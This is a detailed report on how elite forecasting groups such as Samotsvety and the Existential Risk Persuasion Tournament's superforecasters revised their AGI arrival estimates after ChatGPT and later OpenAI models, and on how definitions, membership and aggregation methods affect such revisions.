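# How elite forecasting groups revised their AGI dates after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and reasoning models

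## The forecasters, the model releases and how a revision is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, but definitions vary. Some writers require a machine that beats professionals at almost every desk job, others require an economic upheaval, and a few also require skill with robots. Forecasts of AGI's arrival commonly give either a median year or a fixed-date probability. A median year is the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. A fixed-date probability is the forecaster's estimate of the chance that AGI will arrive by a stated year, such as 2043.

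Surveys of AI researchers have collected such forecasts for years, and so has Metaculus, an open platform where anyone with an account can predict. Fewer forecasts come from elite forecasting groups, whose organisers chose the members for their records at predicting events. Several of these groups made AGI forecasts in 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of the same people forecast again in later years, mostly giving earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, covers company leaders, researchers and three sets of forecasters, and concludes that every group shortened its estimates. It is harder to tell how much of the change came from news about AI, because the groups also changed their questions, members and arithmetic.

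### Who the forecasters are

The superforecasters emerged from a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams competed on about 500 questions, such as whether Robert Mugabe would lose the presidency of Zimbabwe by a given date, and IARPA dropped teams that missed its accuracy targets. According to *Entrepreneur*'s *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters Who Have Turned Future-Gazing Into a Science* (2021), only the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, was left after two years. Each year the project grouped the most accurate 2% of its volunteers into teams, which Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, counts among the reasons for its success.

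The project's commercial successor, Good Judgment Inc., still sells forecasts from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) puts them over 30% ahead of US intelligence analysts who had classified information on the same events. This is the company's account of its own product, though the tournament behind it was real and competitive. The firm now has nearly 200 professional superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* explains that newcomers can qualify by being top performers on Good Judgment Open, a public site with more than 100,000 users.

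The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock also works, assembles panels of superforecasters and experts. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, whom Rose Hadshar and the institute divide into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has run roughly monthly surveys since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of the 67 superforecasters invited from Good Judgment's list took part. LEAP's 339 experts were chosen for their citations, papers at leading conferences, jobs at AI companies or posts at policy institutes. They may know far more about AI, but they weren't chosen for their accuracy as forecasters, so only the superforecasters on these panels make up an elite forecasting group. The superforecasters also spent longer on each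 LEAP survey, a median of 90 minutes against the experts' 44.

Samotsvety is a small independent team that Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started on a forecasting platform now called INFER. It finished first there in 2020 and again, by a wide margin, in 2021. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives the team's 2021 score as -3.259, against -0.889 for the runner-up and -0.267 for the platform's professional forecasters (lower is better). The founders then invited others with strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open. Forecasters there receive a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities they stated and what happened, so lower is again better. The Samotsvety members who list one have scores between 63% and 82% of the median.

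Samotsvety selected members for accuracy, but some joined through social connections, and the group acknowledges that this tilted it towards effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI. Most of the eleven members who forecast AGI in September 2022 had also read a long report on the dangers of power-seeking AI, which the group discussed over several weekly meetings. Lifland, who ran that exercise, trusts the team's forecasts more than a superforecaster average and admits to being biased. 80,000 Hours sees a trade-off, because Samotsvety's members knew more about AI than the XPT's superforecasters, but people who already think AI is a big deal are more likely to join such a group. Both groups also earned their records on near-term events, and that skill may not carry over to forecasting a radically new technology decades away.

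The smallest groups are professional teams that specialize in forecasting AI. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit under Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI (and the author of the 2019 piece on Good Judgment). FutureSearch is a company under Dan Schwarz, previously chief technology officer of Metaculus. Both hire staff without an accuracy threshold, so the forecasting records belong to particular people. Lifland, now at the AI Futures Project, ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Tom Liptay, FutureSearch's director of forecasting, is a superforecaster. Their pools (the people whose forecasts go into a group's figure) can be tiny. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* lists five people on FutureSearch's side of a joint forecast in 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives an aggregate for FutureSearch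 that combines three people's forecasts, and one person's change of mind can move a figure like that by years.

Metaculus also has a selected group, called Pro Forecasters. It has recruited about two dozen, who must score in the top 2% of users, have forecast for at least a year and have a history of explaining their reasoning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. But the Metaculus AGI dates that people usually quote come from the whole community.

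All these groups share people. Lifland belongs to two of them, several Samotsvety members are also Good Judgment superforecasters, and Molly Hickman of Samotsvety worked on the XPT's data at the Forecasting Research Institute. Agreement between two of these groups is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between groups with no people in common.

### Five releases

OpenAI made all five of the systems that mark off the period.

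- **30 November 2022, ChatGPT.** A free chat program showed the general public that one language model could answer questions, draft prose and write short computer programs.
- **14 March 2023, GPT-4.** OpenAI reported a score around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where the previous model had landed around the bottom tenth.
- **12 September 2024, o1 (preview version).** The first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, showed that more computing time per question buys better answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard high-school mathematics contest, against 12% for its ordinary model GPT-4o.
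- **20 December 2024, o3 (announced; general release 16 April 2025).** OpenAI reported about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems of the sort that can occupy a doctoral student for days. Earlier models had managed about 2%.
- **7 August 2025, GPT-5.** OpenAI put quick answers and long reasoning into one product. The evaluator METR estimated that GPT-5 could finish, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, which was close to the existing trend.

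Samotsvety's first forecast and the XPT both came before ChatGPT. LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, came after o3 and around the time of GPT-5. These dates show what forecasters could have known, but learning why they changed their forecasts requires looking at the reasons they gave, where they gave any.

### Three measures of a revision

A revision is the difference between two forecasts that the same group published at different times. The most familiar measure is the shift in the median year. For example, a group whose median moved from 2060 to 2045 has revised its forecast 15 years earlier.

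Another measure is the shift in years remaining, meaning the number of years between the date of a forecast and its median year. It equals the shift in the median year plus the time that passed between the two forecasts. 80,000 Hours uses this measure when it reports that the Metaculus estimate fell from 50 years to five in four years. Four years of that 45-year drop came from the passage of time, and the other 41 came from forecasters moving the median year earlier.

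The last measure needs a fixed date. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25 and a 50% chance is odds of 1. If a group gave AGI by 2040 a 20% chance and later gives it 50%, the odds have quadrupled.

Take two invented groups that both forecast in January 2023 and again in January 2025:

| | Group A | Group B |
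|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2063, then 2045 | 2035, then 2031 |
| Shift in median year | 18 years earlier | 4 years earlier |
| Years remaining | 40, then 20 | 12, then 6 |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 10%, then 15% | 25%, then 45% |
| Change in odds by 2030 | × 1.6 | × 2.5 |

Group A's median year moved dramatically, while Group B's barely changed. Both groups halved the number of years remaining until their median, and Group B changed its odds of AGI by 2030 more than Group A did. All three comparisons are correct. A distant median can shift a lot on a modest change of opinion about the next decade, for example from 2063 to 2045.

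This report measures revisions in odds, although the difference in percentage points is simpler, because a percentage point means more near the ends of the scale. Adamczewski (2024) gives an example in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* One survey respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the curve that analysts fitted to that person's answers gave it 99.98%. The difference is about ten percentage points, but the odds differ by a factor of 777, which is enough to move a forecast from 50% to above 99.8%.

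The factor by which a forecaster's odds rise also measures how strong they judged the new evidence to be, if nothing else changed between the two forecasts. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how probable the evidence is if AGI will come by the date, divided by how probable it is if AGI will not. Both forecasts must use the same date, and the result depends on which date that is. If a group publishes only a median year, readers have to guess the rest of its distribution to compare odds.

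### What moves a number besides news about AI

Comparing forecasts from different rounds shows how far a group's views have moved only if nothing else has changed, and changes in definition distort the comparison most. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers ought to be close. However, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, and the survey team could not account for the gap. A group that switched from one wording to the other between rounds would appear to have moved its forecast by 69 years, even if nobody in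 it had learned anything new.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts repeated forecasts by fifteen people and organisations under one definition, although it describes that definition as "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

Conditions attached to a question affect forecasts as definitions do, but readers miss them more easily. In September 2022 the same eleven Samotsvety forecasters gave an 81% chance of "transformative AI" by 2100 provided no catastrophe came first, and a 73% chance of AGI by 2100 without that condition. The odds differ by a factor of 1.6, though many readers would take the two questions for one. The AI Futures Project had for some time left it unclear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters assumed one thing while its documents implied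 another. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) settles on dates that assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so any comparison with the project's older dates has to account for that assumption.

A group's forecast can shift because its membership changed, even if nobody revised their estimate. Samotsvety's eleven forecasters put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%, while the five who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before joining put it at 26%. If the other six had left before a second round, the group's forecast would have fallen from 32% to 26% without any of the remaining five changing their estimates. The same departures would have raised the forecast for AGI by 2100, which the five put at 77% and the full group at 73%. Comparing only people who answered the same question both times avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts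 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does this for 264 panelists when it measures how their view of AI's impact on society changed over nine months.

A group's forecast also depends on how its members' forecasts are combined. In an example from Adamczewski, two people give 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the two odds together and takes the square root, gives 3.2%. If the first person drops to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. Which method is better depends on whether one believes people who say 0.1%. Samotsvety discards the single highest and lowest forecasts, then takes the geometric mean of odds for the rest. Choices about how to combine forecasts can move a date by decades. When Adamczewski reworked the 2023 researcher survey, pooling the task and occupation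 questions and using medians instead of averages, the 50% year came out at 2073. The original analysis of the same answers had given 2047 and 2116.

Specialist teams often calculate a date from a model, so a change in the model's design can also change the date. In April 2025, Lifland's two models gave 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone short of AGI, while his overall judgment was 2030. A month later he corrected the models after criticism, which made each model's date two years later. The team later found a programming error in one of them that had shifted its date by about nine months.

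The way a question is asked can change the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which a milestone had a given chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, their name for the task version, the first group reached 50% at 17 years out and the second at 34. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critic's post, cites an extreme case from a 2023 institute survey on human extinction. The median estimate shrank 750,000-fold when respondents had to answer as "1 in X" and saw the odds of rare events such as lightning strikes. That question is very different from AGI dates, and practised forecasters may be less affected, but the result is a reason for caution about very small probabilities.

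LEAP's question from the spring of 2026 shows a less obvious version of the problem. The institute asked for the chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then for the year *if* that happens. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Because the 2050 date assumes that the panelists will agree, it is earlier than the experts' overall median year. With an 80% chance of agreement, the overall probability reaches 50% only when 62.5% of the conditional distribution has passed (0.5 divided by 0.8). The experts put the halfway mark of that distribution at 2050 and the three-quarter mark at 2065, so the overall median would be around 2057, about seven years later than the conditional one. This is a rough figure, since it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's view.

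### The passing of time

Even if a group keeps the same definition, members and methods, its numbers will change as time passes. In the simplest case, a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance, *h*, of arriving each year, given that it has not already arrived. The probability of getting through *n* years without AGI is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the median is the *n* that makes this one half. If *h* is 3.4%, *n* is 20 years, so in January 2023 the forecaster publishes a median year of 2043.

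If a year passes without AGI and the forecaster still puts its chance of arriving at 3.4% a year, the median is still 20 years away. The median is therefore 2044 for a forecast made in January 2024 and 2046 for one made in January 2026. It moves one year later for each year without AGI, even though the forecaster's view hasn't changed.

If the forecaster publishes 2043 again in January 2026, the forecast has changed even though the headline date hasn't. For the median to be only 17 years away, the yearly chance has to rise from 3.4% to 4.0%, so the forecaster must now think AGI is more likely in any given year. The same applies to probabilities for a fixed date. If *h* stays the same, the chance of AGI by 2043 falls from 50% to about 45% after three years without AGI, because fewer years remain. A forecaster who still says 50% has in effect raised the odds by a factor of 1.25.

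The one-year-per-year rule holds exactly only if the yearly chance of AGI is constant. More generally, the shift in the median depends on how much probability the forecaster had placed on the years that have passed. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance to AGI arriving in those three years and it didn't arrive, the median should move to what used to be the 55% point of the forecast. If the forecaster expected AGI in a narrow window around 2043 and gave almost no probability to earlier years, its absence in those years is almost no evidence, so the median should stay at 2043 and repeating that date means the forecaster's view hasn't changed.

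The effect doesn't appear at all in questions with a moving deadline. Samotsvety's 2022 question about AGI "in the next 20 years" referred to 2042, but the same question a year later would refer to 2043. Adamczewski notes that the researcher surveys also use a set number of years from the survey date, so each survey covers different calendar years. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the answer to such a question never changes, while the probability of AGI by any fixed year keeps falling.

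## Samotsvety, September 2022 to January 2023

Samotsvety published two AGI forecasts less than five months apart, and ChatGPT came out between them. In September 2022 the group put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%. In January 2023 it gave a median year of 2041, and its new figures imply a chance of about 51% by the end of the same 20-year period. Few before-and-after comparisons are cleaner, because mostly the same people forecast both times and little time had passed. The main difficulty is that the group changed its definition of AGI between the two forecasts.

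### The September forecast

Lifland surveyed the group after a reader asked for its numbers in the comments on one of his blog posts. The FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November, had also asked for forecasts on three questions about AGI. The eleven forecasters gave a combined 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, with individual answers from 10% to 70%, and a 73% chance by 2100, with answers from 45% to 80%. Samotsvety gave no reasons for these numbers because the forecasters were short of time.

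The foundation used an economic definition of AGI, under which AGI would have arrived once there were "AI systems that power a comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)" to the one that would follow if cheap AI could fully substitute for human labor. Two weeks later the foundation's Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) explained the definition by asking readers to imagine that for any job a human can do, some computer program does it for $25 an hour or less, and that whole companies consist of AI managers and AI workers. AI that fell short of this, for example by leaving emotional support to people, would still qualify if the transformation was about as large. Human extinction caused by AI would qualify automatically, even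 though it wouldn't show up as economic growth.

Samotsvety's probabilities were high compared with those of others who used this definition. Beckstead's own probabilities were 20% by January 2043 and 60% by 2100. The XPT's superforecasters gave 13% by 2070 when Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them after the tournament.

### The January forecast

The second forecast also began with a request. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, was preparing a review of published AGI forecasts and asked the group to update its own. The forecasters met on 21 January 2023, 52 days after ChatGPT's release, and Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, published the results three days later. This time readers could see all eight individual forecasts (the labels skip F2):

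| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | Median year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | none |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | none |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
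| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| **Mean** | **31%** | **63%** | **81%** | **2026** | **2041** | **2164** |

F1 and F6 gave no 90% year because they put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 80% to 90%, thinking a catastrophe might come first. The group also warned that its 2030 figure depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, and considered AGI by 2030 roughly 20% more likely if China did neither.

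The 2041 date is the average of eight forecasters' median years. Six of those medians are 2039 or earlier, but F8's 2050 and F9's 2060 raise the average. The median of the eight is 2038. In the comments under the announcement, a reader called EdoArad argued that forecasters are about as likely to overestimate the years remaining by a factor of two as to underestimate them by the same factor. On that view, the natural average is the geometric mean of the years remaining, which gives 2040.

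Samotsvety published ranges around its averages too, including a "95% CI" of 2024 to 2059 for the median year. It would be easy to read this as the period in which the group was 95% sure that AGI would arrive. But the range is just the mean of the eight answers plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, so it describes how far the forecasters disagreed with each other. (F9's 2060 falls outside it anyway.)

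David Atkinson reanalyzed the same data while adding the new forecast to Epoch AI's review. He fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve often used for waiting times, to each person's answers, then combined the eight curves using the geometric mean of odds. The combined curve reaches 50% in 2043, two years later than the group's own figure. It is at 28% by 2030, about 60% by 2050 and 89% by 2100.

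The 89% figure for 2100 is less reliable than the others because a gamma distribution always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent forecasters like F1 and F6, who think AGI may never come. Only two of the eight forecasters gave a probability of at least 89% for that year. Epoch AI warns that such curves will misrepresent forecasters' beliefs in some important ways.

### The size of the revision

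The two forecasts share only one date, 2100. To compare them over the 20-year period, which ran to late 2042, one has to interpolate between the January figures for 2030 and 2050. Late 2042 is a little under two-thirds of the way from one to the other:

31% + (12.7 ÷ 20) × (63% − 31%) ≈ 51%

| | September 2022 | January 2023 | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by late 2042 | 32% | 51% | × 2.2 |
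| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 81% | × 1.6 |

The straight-line assumption is crude, but it has little effect on the answer. Atkinson's curves reach 50% in 2043, which makes the factor for 2042 about 2.1. The factor for 2100 is less certain, since it would be 3.0 with his 89% instead of the group's 81%.

The Future Fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 45%, a 3.3-fold increase in the odds. Samotsvety's revision, made over one winter, was about two-thirds as large in log odds.

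Disagreement within the group changed even more than the average did. In September, the most confident forecaster gave a 70% chance of AGI within 20 years and the least confident gave 10%, a 21-fold difference in odds. Interpolating each January forecast in the same way gives a range of about 36% to 62% for 2042, a less than threefold difference in odds. The top of the range fell slightly, so the average rose because the low answers disappeared. The published figures don't show whether the forecaster at 10% changed their mind or didn't take part in January.

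### Comparing like with like

Between the two forecasts, the group changed how it combined answers, who answered and what it asked. The change in how it combined answers made almost no difference. The January headline figures are plain averages, but combining the eight forecasts with the trimmed geometric mean of odds, as Lifland did in September, gives almost exactly the same results, 51% for late 2042 and 82% for 2100. Nobody gave a very low probability, which would have made the two methods differ more.

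The pool of forecasters changed a little, though Samotsvety called the two sets "very similar". In January the group thanked ten people for joining the discussion or submitting forecasts, and eight of them had forecast in September (assuming that Lifland was the eleventh forecaster in his own survey). At least six of the eight January forecasts therefore came from people who had answered before. Juan Cambeiro, Molly Hickman and Alex Lyzhov took part only in September. There is no sign that these three were the group's sceptics, but if they had all given 10%, the lowest answer anyone gave, the September figure without them would have been 45% instead of 32%. Departures could therefore in principle account for much of the rise, although that case is far-fetched.

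The new definition is a bigger worry. In January the group dropped the economic test and adapted a question from Metaculus. AGI would now arrive at the moment somebody developed a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a "top-5%" human with access to experts on various topics. The group specified the terms as follows:

- A top-5% human answers a range of general and specialist knowledge questions better than 95% of the population.
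- In an adversarial test, the judges make a good-faith attempt to unmask the AI, and the human contestants make a good-faith attempt to show that they are human.
- The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human contestants.

Read literally, this test could be much harder for an AI than taking over people's jobs. On the day of the meeting, Sempere (2023) argued in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* that judges may be able to spot an AI long after it has become economically important. A language model might write blandly, miss the latest news or fail to read pictures made of text characters, and still do valuable work. He noted that the image generator DALL-E 2 struggled with teeth but made a picture he was happy to use on his social media profiles.

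The group knew about this problem and told forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit" rather than "as is". A commenter called aogara accepted Sempere's point but added the opposite one, that an AI could pass the test and still change the economy very little, because of regulation or because it cost more than human workers. Such an AI might also pose no great danger to humanity. He would have preferred forecasts of economic growth, of existential risk, or of the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of every earlier year's. Yagudin answered that the "in spirit" instruction was meant to keep the forecast from depending on edge cases. Sempere objected to growth as a measure because GDP leaves out much of the value that something like Wikipedia creates. Aogara finally allowed that it was fair to gesture at a concept that everyone recognizes but nobody can define, but thought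 that this one breaks down in important ways.

Aogara's objection matters more for the revision than Sempere's. Forecasters had instructions to ignore the quirks that make the literal Turing test so hard. If they had applied the test to the letter, their dates would have been later, and the rise from 32% to 51% would understate how far their views had moved. Without those quirks, the test requires roughly "an AI as capable as a very capable person". Such an AI could exist for some years before it transformed the economy on the scale that the September definition required, so the change of definition probably made the January dates earlier, if it had any effect.

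Some of the doubling in the odds may come from the new wording of the definition, but probably less than half. Suppose the forecasters expected economic transformation to follow five years after an AI that met the January definition. The probability they gave to transformation by late 2042 would then equal the probability they gave to such an AI by late 2037, which is about 43%, and the odds would have risen by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.2. The lag would have to be about 12 years for the definition to explain the whole revision. That seems too long for people who took the concept "in spirit", and the group compared its old and new numbers directly without mentioning the definition as a cause.

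### The reasons the group gave

Samotsvety said its forecasts changed because the forecasters had had more time to think, had come to rely less on base rates, and had gained experience with current AI systems and seen what others were doing with them.

As part of their extra thinking, the forecasters considered how far to distrust the arguments they had read. People who find the case for early AGI convincing tend to spend years refining it, while people who don't usually work on something else, so a newcomer will meet more good arguments for early AGI than against it. The group called this a selection effect. It said that working through such considerations had contributed to the change, but didn't say what the forecasters concluded about this one.

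Some members took their base rate from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success after a run of failures. After *n* failed attempts and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year from 1957 to 2022 counts as one failed attempt to build AGI, there have been 66 failures, and the rule gives a chance of about 1.5% for 2023 and 23% for the next 20 years. The group also mentioned "semi-informative priors", Tom Davidson's more careful version of this method. Davidson starts from a lower chance of success and also considers counting attempts by the amount of research done. In Epoch AI's summary, his method gives only 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

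Some forecasters still gave these methods substantial weight in January, but the group as a whole had moved towards what it called more direct considerations. These included how AI progress might look year by year, how likely a slowdown was, and whether there would be a war over Taiwan. Epoch AI, which included the September forecast in the first version of its review, thought this shift was a large factor in the group's shorter timelines.

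A shift like this can change a forecast substantially even if the forecaster learns nothing new about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to Davidson's 11% by 2050 and to the 47% from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford as much computing as nature needed to produce human intelligence. The combined forecast is 29%. Giving Cotra's model 80% of the weight raises it to 40%, which increases the odds by a factor of 1.6. A change of method alone could therefore account for most of Samotsvety's revision.

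Only the third reason could involve ChatGPT. The members had spent "significant time interacting with state of the art systems" and had watched other people build new applications on them. They also cited Microsoft's talks with OpenAI about investing billions more, which are evidence about future spending on AI development and only indirectly about what the systems could do.

The group did not name ChatGPT in these reasons. ChatGPT was the most talked-about AI system in the world in January 2023, and forecasters who had been trying out the state of the art had almost certainly used it. But they could also have been using DALL-E 2 and earlier language models, as Sempere's essay suggests, and Samotsvety did not say how much each of its three reasons contributed to the revision. A forecast from October or November might have shown whether the numbers were already rising before ChatGPT's release,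 but there is none. It's reasonable to think that ChatGPT contributed to the doubling, but the evidence doesn't establish that it caused it, because the forecasters could have spent more time thinking and put less weight on base rates even if ChatGPT had not been released.

The two explanations may also be connected. A forecaster who relies on Laplace's rule can't adjust for a new chatbot, because the rule counts only years without AGI, and 2022 was another such year. Forecasters who picture AI progress year by year can respond to a release immediately. Impressive systems might also have persuaded some members that base rates were the wrong tool, which would make the change of method partly a response to those systems. The reasons Samotsvety gave are too brief to settle this. They apply to the group as a whole and don't explain why F1 expected AGI in 2034 and F9 in 2060.

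Outsiders can't check the year-by-year reasoning either. A reader asked whether the group was also making one-year forecasts about AI, which would help people decide how much to trust the long-range ones. Yagudin replied that he had recorded some "soft expectations" about the next generation of language models and had encouraged others to do the same. He did not intend to post his on the forum, and he hadn't yet written down his year-by-year expectations in much detail.

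### No later estimate

The group has not published another AGI date. As of May 2026, Samotsvety's blog listed nothing on the subject after January 2023, and its most recent post was from October 2024. In that post, Samotsvety (2024) reported seven members' estimates of the chance that various catastrophes would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. The combined estimate for AI was about 10%, and individual estimates ranged from 1% to 40%.

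One anonymous member mentioned a roughly 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, but this is probably not a typical view in the group, and it is not an updated group forecast. The same member put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 70% if superintelligence arrives and 20% if it doesn't, or 40% overall, which matches the highest answer in the group. For AGI, the post refers readers to the 2022 and 2023 forecasts. Lifland has published newer dates, but with other teams.

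The January 2023 forecast is therefore still the one people cite. 80,000 Hours quotes Samotsvety at about 28% by 2030, but that figure comes from Atkinson's refit, and the group's own figure was 31%. 80,000 Hours also mistakenly lists the forecast as using the same definition as Metaculus's four-part AGI question, which includes robotics. Samotsvety's forecasters were answering a question about a Turing test that had no robotics requirement.

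## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up survey, June 2022 to February 2023

Samotsvety's forecast of September 2022 overlapped with a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). After the tournament closed, its organisers asked the same participants further questions about AGI in a follow-up survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023. ChatGPT came out in the survey's first month. Samotsvety raised its chance of AGI over that winter, but the superforecasters' chance of AGI by 2070 fell from about 42% to 13%. Most of that fall probably comes from a change the organisers made to the question, since ChatGPT is unlikely to have persuaded the superforecasters that AGI was further off.

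### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT to estimate the chances of human extinction and lesser catastrophes by 2100, from causes such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. AGI dates were a sideline. Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, described four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

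1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The institute merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

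Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and good explanations could win prizes. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, counts 59 questions and says participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophes, but each person received only a random selection from 45 other questions and could choose to answer more. The AGI questions seem to have been among the 45, since only about 30 superforecasters answered them.

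Published accounts differ on how many of the 169 participants were superforecasters, though this doesn't affect any of the forecasts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80, while others count 89. The higher number fits the follow-up survey better, because 78 superforecasters answered it without any reward, and a response rate of 88% (78 of 89) is more believable than 98% (78 of 80).

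For questions that would resolve soon, the institute set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. A bonus that depended on events in 2100 wouldn't motivate participants, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' answers, and scored better the closer they came. They couldn't see those answers, but they could assume that a skilled group would land near the truth, so their own best estimate was also a sensible guess at the group's. The method only works with a well-chosen group. Karger points out that participants asked to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated topic might do best to say 50%, whatever they believed themselves.

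Karger and colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, split into three groups of 500. On short-run questions, the group that predicted the answers of a panel of superforecasters was about as accurate as the group paid for matching the real outcomes. Both were more accurate than the third group, which had no reward.

### The forecasts on 31 October 2022

The institute asked about AGI in two ways. For "advanced AI", participants gave the year in which a single system would first meet four criteria:

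- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test.
- It answers questions across diverse fields with high competency.
- It does well on interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

Participants also estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by certain dates that AGI exists. This left the definition of AGI to Bostrom. One team listed the creation of AGI and "Nick Bostrom Convincing" as separate possible obstacles.

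These were the median answers when forecasting closed:

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts answered the question about advanced AI, and only five answered the Bostrom question, so their figures deserve little weight. The "all experts" figures come from at most 24 people, some of whom specialised in nuclear war or pandemics.

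Karger thought the experts and superforecasters were remarkably close on AI progress, compared with how much they disagreed about its dangers. Their forecasts look less close when expressed as odds, since the experts' odds that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 were 3.2 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters also expected AGI much later than the Metaculus community, which then expected it by 2040 even on a question with stricter criteria than the XPT's.

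Team discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' answers by 38% on advanced AI and by 42% on the Bostrom question, but it did much less to bring those answers closer to the experts'. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate.

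The same review argues that questions with checkable criteria produce earlier dates because the criteria describe a narrower and easier target than most people's idea of AGI. The superforecasters' answers are consistent with this. A straight line between their Bostrom figures for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years after their date for advanced AI. For the experts, the gap is about ten years.

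### What the teams made of recent progress

Each team wrote up its members' reasons. The teams finished before ChatGPT's release but knew how fast the field was moving. They cited GPT-3, Google's language model LaMDA, the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and Gato, a DeepMind system that used one network for many tasks. One team thought an AI might pass the Turing test within a decade if language models kept improving as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and, according to rumour, from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

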